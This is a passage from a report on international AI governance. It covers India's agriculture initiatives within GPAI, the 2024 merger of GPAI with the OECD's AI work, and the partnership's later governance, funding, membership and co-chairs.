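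India's main contribution was a virtual meeting on 3 April 2024, with 95 attendees from 24 countries. A speaker said advisers in Colombia had used satellite images to guide farmers, who then needed 30% less fertiliser. Participants also said such tools are hard to build elsewhere because smallholders have little incentive to share data and location-specific datasets are difficult to get. One of the meeting's key aims was to create a repository of AI tools to which countries could contribute. This would also have given CAIGP something to share. MeitY's report does not say that anyone built the repository, and GPAI's later declarations do not mention it.

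The July session mostly covered work that was going on anyway. Its speakers presented AgriStack, the Indian government's system of digital farm records, and CottonAce, an app that advises cotton farmers on when to spray. CottonAce had reached about 116,000 farmers. Neither project resulted from the GPAI declaration, though both may be useful models for other countries.

Agriculture has stayed on GPAI's agenda longer than CAIGP has. The July 2024 declaration omitted agriculture, but the ministers in Belgrade listed "sustainable agriculture" as a topic. In February 2026, the council's six key projects included a study of AI's effects on "agriculture and other priority sectors".

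On the day of that council meeting, the Netherlands, Indonesia and the OECD held a session on AI and food at the AI Impact Summit, which Digital Watch's *Transforming Agriculture* (2026) summarises. Afterwards, the OECD's *AI for inclusive and resilient agri-food systems* suggested that GPAI could study which farm data countries most need to share and how to make their systems compatible, compare tools designed around small farmers, and find out why so many promising pilots never spread. The council's 2026 statement does not report a finished study on farming, or any farmers who had benefited from GPAI's new priority.

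## How GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work under India's chair

When India took the lead in December 2023, the OECD's agreement to host GPAI's secretariat was about to expire. Members had negotiated over a new agreement during 2023, but the talks failed, according to GPAI's concept note on the merger (2024), which does not explain why. Members extended the old arrangement to 30 June 2024, so India had about six months to get them to agree on a permanent one.

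### What was wrong with the old GPAI

In a September 2024 critique, Brookings identified three weaknesses in GPAI that a new hosting agreement alone would not have fixed: control by two countries, unstable funding and an unclear mandate.

Brookings argues that Canada and France had really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Their centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the working groups, so other governments, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute to the substantive work. Members came to feel that GPAI belonged to its two founders.

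This structure also made it hard to raise money. Governments can fund an international organisation fairly easily, but they find it nearly impossible to fund another government's institute. GPAI had also attracted members by letting them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Everyone was slow to realise that the secretariat needed proper funding, and staff turnover was high as a result. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

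Brookings argues that the dispute over whether experts should shape policy did the most fundamental damage, because it frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results. Meanwhile, the OECD and its own network of AI experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking incidents. Experts who wanted governments to use their work had good reason to work with the OECD instead.

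Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the critique, used to direct the OECD's work on science and technology, so his confidence that the merger "will address these problems" is unsurprising. His account of the problems is more persuasive, because GPAI's members did fail to agree on a new hosting arrangement.

### Two options and a deadline

At the December summit, India proposed a small working group to decide what structure would suit GPAI best. Officials and ministers welcomed the idea. Eighteen of the 29 members joined the group at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024.

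On 7 March the Executive Council received two options. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body the same day.

The concept note does not record the arguments, but moving out of the OECD had drawbacks. GPAI would have had less than four months to find a host, staff and money, and it would have kept the structure that members already disliked. The move might also have displeased the United States, which had backed the OECD as host. A joint body, by contrast, needed no new funding agreement because the OECD's financial rules would apply.

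The Executive Council sent the working group back to work out the details and gave it four priorities. The new body was to keep GPAI's "identity and brand", include a wider range of countries, serve its members, and make it easier to work with experts and publish different kinds of work.

Officials approved the plan on 4 June on condition that the note be revised to explain the role of the Expert Support Centres more clearly. One member, not named in the note, then asked for more detail on equal treatment and control of the budget. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement expired, to comment in writing. Silence counted as consent, and ministers had far less than the usual two weeks to object.

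When ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July, with Jitin Prasada in the chair, they had little left to decide. India's Press Information Bureau reported that they reached a consensus "after extensive discussions and deliberations". Such discussions had taken place over the previous six months, but probably not that afternoon. The ministers attached the 26 June version to their declaration unchanged.

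About half of the 2024 declaration's 19 paragraphs concern the merger. In them, GPAI's ministers announced "a renewed vision for GPAI through an integrated partnership with the OECD". They promised every member equal participation and invited other countries to join, whether or not they belonged to either organisation. They also reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD Recommendation on AI and to a similar recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

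### How the merged partnership works

The top level of the new structure resembles the old one, but officials now make decisions differently and have more control over what GPAI publishes.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Ministerial Council, once a year | Council, normally once a year |
| Officials | Executive Council, three times a year | Plenary, at least twice a year |
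| Preparation | Steering Committee of a few governments and experts | Steering Group of interested governments, outside groups and experts |
| Decisions | Mostly by two-thirds, if anyone objected | By consensus |
| Experts | GPAI's own group | One community with the OECD's experts |
| Annual payment | €54,000 | €20,000 for members outside the OECD budget |

The Plenary is the main working body. It approves the work programme and budget, decides on new members and chooses its chair or co-chairs each year. Ministers give general direction and endorse the results. The Steering Group prepares proposals, perhaps once a month, but cannot make decisions. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community have seats on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers, as do the three Expert Support Centres.

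The Plenary also discusses AI policy and can approve guidance documents and frameworks, whereas the 2022 rulebook had steered GPAI away from policy. GPAI now takes part in the OECD's policy work, which brings it closer to the role Kavita Bhatia had wanted for it.

GPAI's experts lost some freedom in exchange. They used to be solely responsible for their reports. For an official report, the secretariat now drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. The secretariat then writes the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary must approve it before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos.

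Experts and support centres can still run projects outside the official programme, under a separate "affiliated" brand. They must first notify the members, who have three weeks to comment, and the partnership's budget does not pay for these projects. Canada, France and Japan still fund their own centres, so the merger did not entirely end the founders' special position. The note does not provide for new centres, though members can nominate national AI institutes to take part.

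Both kinds of project are now under way. At the November 2025 Plenary, the secretariat proposed an official project on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and the three centres reported on their own projects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). NICT, a Japanese research institute, runs the Tokyo centre. By the fifth Plenary, in Paris in June 2026, the Tokyo centre had interviewed companies and other organisations in several countries for the agentic AI project, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026). The centre's head presented an analysis of the resulting case studies.

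The OECD's core budget for AI, to which all OECD countries contribute, pays for most of the secretariat. Members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, €34,000 less than the earlier contribution. The eight current non-OECD members would together pay €160,000 a year, only a few per cent of what Brookings thinks a new body needs. The merger therefore gave GPAI steadier funding but made it depend heavily on OECD countries. Whoever hosts a Council meeting still has to pay for it.

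### Equal footing, but under OECD rules

In December 2023, GPAI's ministers committed themselves to its "independent and unique identity". By March 2024, when officials asked to keep the "identity and brand", they had stopped using the word "independent". In their declaration later that year, the ministers recalled the 2023 commitment, but the only 2023 pledge they reaffirmed was to seek a diverse membership.

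The best argument for the deal is that India and the other non-OECD members, which already had equal votes in the old GPAI, gained an equal say in work that had belonged to the OECD. The concept note rules out distinctions between members "in any aspect of the operation" of the partnership, including its work programme and the admission of new countries. The OECD was also arranging to make citizens of every member country eligible for secretariat jobs, which suggests that Indians had not normally been able to apply.

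Consensus strengthens that position because India, like every other member, can now block a report or a new member on its own. At the Belgrade summit in December 2024, someone suggested that the declaration mention UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which ministers had endorsed in New Delhi five months earlier. The chair left the reference out because the members did not all agree, according to GPAI's meeting record (2025).

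It is harder to tell how much of the equal treatment India itself secured. India proposed the working group, chaired the Executive Council and had good reason to want equality. But Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore also had good reason to want it, and any of them could have been the unnamed member that asked for clearer terms in June.

GPAI gave the OECD control over much of its daily work. The partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. OECD staff write its reports and organise its events, whereas GPAI's old secretariat had stayed out of the substance of the experts' work. Members approve the partnership's budget, but it then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, on which India has no vote. Members can adopt their own working methods, but only by consensus, and 38 of the 44 countries in the merged body belonged to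 the OECD.

The participants described the result differently. The OECD (2024) announced that the two organisations were "joining forces". The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) called it a merger, and NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) described it as "the integration of GPAI into the OECD". In Belgrade, GPAI's ministers confirmed that it was still called GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty".

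The Tokyo centre's description is the most accurate. GPAI kept its name and its members' equal rights, but it relies on the OECD for its rules, staff and most of its money, so it is not independent in any ordinary sense. It had little independence before the merger, though, because the OECD already hosted its secretariat and two governments controlled most of its projects. The ministers could have said so in July instead of recalling their commitment to independence without renewing it.

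### Who belongs now

The old GPAI had 28 member countries, 22 of them in the OECD. The merger automatically added the other 16 OECD countries, bringing the total to 44, with 38 in the OECD and six outside it. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the total to 46 in February 2026. These totals exclude the EU, which is also a member.

Slovakia gained most visibly from automatic entry. According to Digital Watch, it was not yet a GPAI member in October 2023 and was asking how non-members could take part in the New Delhi summit. It was co-chair of GPAI within a year.

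The merger did less to fulfil the pledge to seek low- and middle-income members. By the World Bank's income groups, seven of the 28 countries in the old GPAI were middle-income: Argentina, Brazil, India, Mexico, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye. Colombia and Costa Rica joined through the OECD, bringing the total to nine of 44, so the middle-income share fell from a quarter to about a fifth. Costa Rica has since moved into the high-income group, which also includes Malta and Saudi Arabia. GPAI has no low-income members, and every country that has joined by applying since the merger is high-income.

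The regional balance is similar. On the OECD's current list, 28 of the 46 countries are European, not counting Türkiye. Latin America has six if Mexico is included. Senegal is the only African member, and India is the only South Asian one. But Saudi Arabia widened GPAI's reach as its first Arab member, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026).

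Brookings considers the merged body diverse enough to avoid criticism that it isn't inclusive, and small enough to get things done. Its members come from six continents, as Brookings points out, but only one member country is in Africa.

Joining is now easier in some ways. Countries can apply at any time, and the fee is small for a government. But they must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that they are active in promoting responsible AI, and be able to nominate qualified experts, which could be difficult for a poor country with few specialists. Every existing member must then agree to admit the applicant. Peru, which could not join through OECD membership, had expressed interest at the same forum as Slovakia but is still not on the list.

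### From India to Korea and Singapore

The transition plan made India and Slovakia co-chairs for the rest of 2024, India because it was GPAI's Lead Chair and Slovakia because it chaired the OECD's working party on AI. The first Plenary met on 12 and 13 November, and the OECD's Secretary-General later thanked both countries for steering the new partnership "as co-chairs" (OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024)).

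Serbia took over the Council at the Belgrade summit on 3 and 4 December, before a year as co-chair with Slovakia. Serbia's science minister, Jelena Begović, presided, and Prasada spoke for India as the 2024 chair. The ministers credited India with raising GPAI's profile through its virtual meetings. They also supported Serbia's efforts to "drive consensus on its new model", so some details were evidently still unsettled.

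Under the old three-year rotation, India would have spent 2025 as Outgoing Support Chair. Serbia had expected the same sequence, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia will chair GPAI for next three years*. The new structure has no outgoing chair, so India never took up the role. When Slovakia planned a GPAI summit for November 2025, the ministerial group that was to advise on it consisted only of the two co-chairs, according to the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit (Bratislava, 25-26 November 2025)* (2025). India could still sit on the Steering Group, but only on the same terms as any other interested member.

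The Bratislava summit seems not to have gone ahead as planned. Slovakia intended to hold a ministerial Council and adopt a "Bratislava Declaration", but the OECD's list of GPAI declarations has none from Bratislava. Slovakia did host an AI forum that week, but Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, describes its three main events as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills. France had co-hosted a ministerial meeting in Paris early that year with Serbia and Slovakia, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Romania took part without being a GPAI member, so that was probably a wider event than a Council.

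Korea and Singapore became co-chairs in 2026, according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Each pair so far has combined an OECD country with a non-OECD country, although the concept note does not require this. If members keep to that pattern, non-OECD countries such as India will have a much better chance of leading GPAI again than their share of the membership would give them.

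The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit. MeitY hosted the meeting, and Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea chaired it, although the 2024 plan had called for the chairs to host. Ministers welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia. Malta's government had announced its accession a week earlier in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026).

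According to GPAI's summary of the meeting, the ministers also praised "the success of the integrated partnership" and wanted to make it easier for companies to report on how they follow the G7's voluntary code for AI developers. That is closer to policy work than anything GPAI's rules encouraged before the merger.
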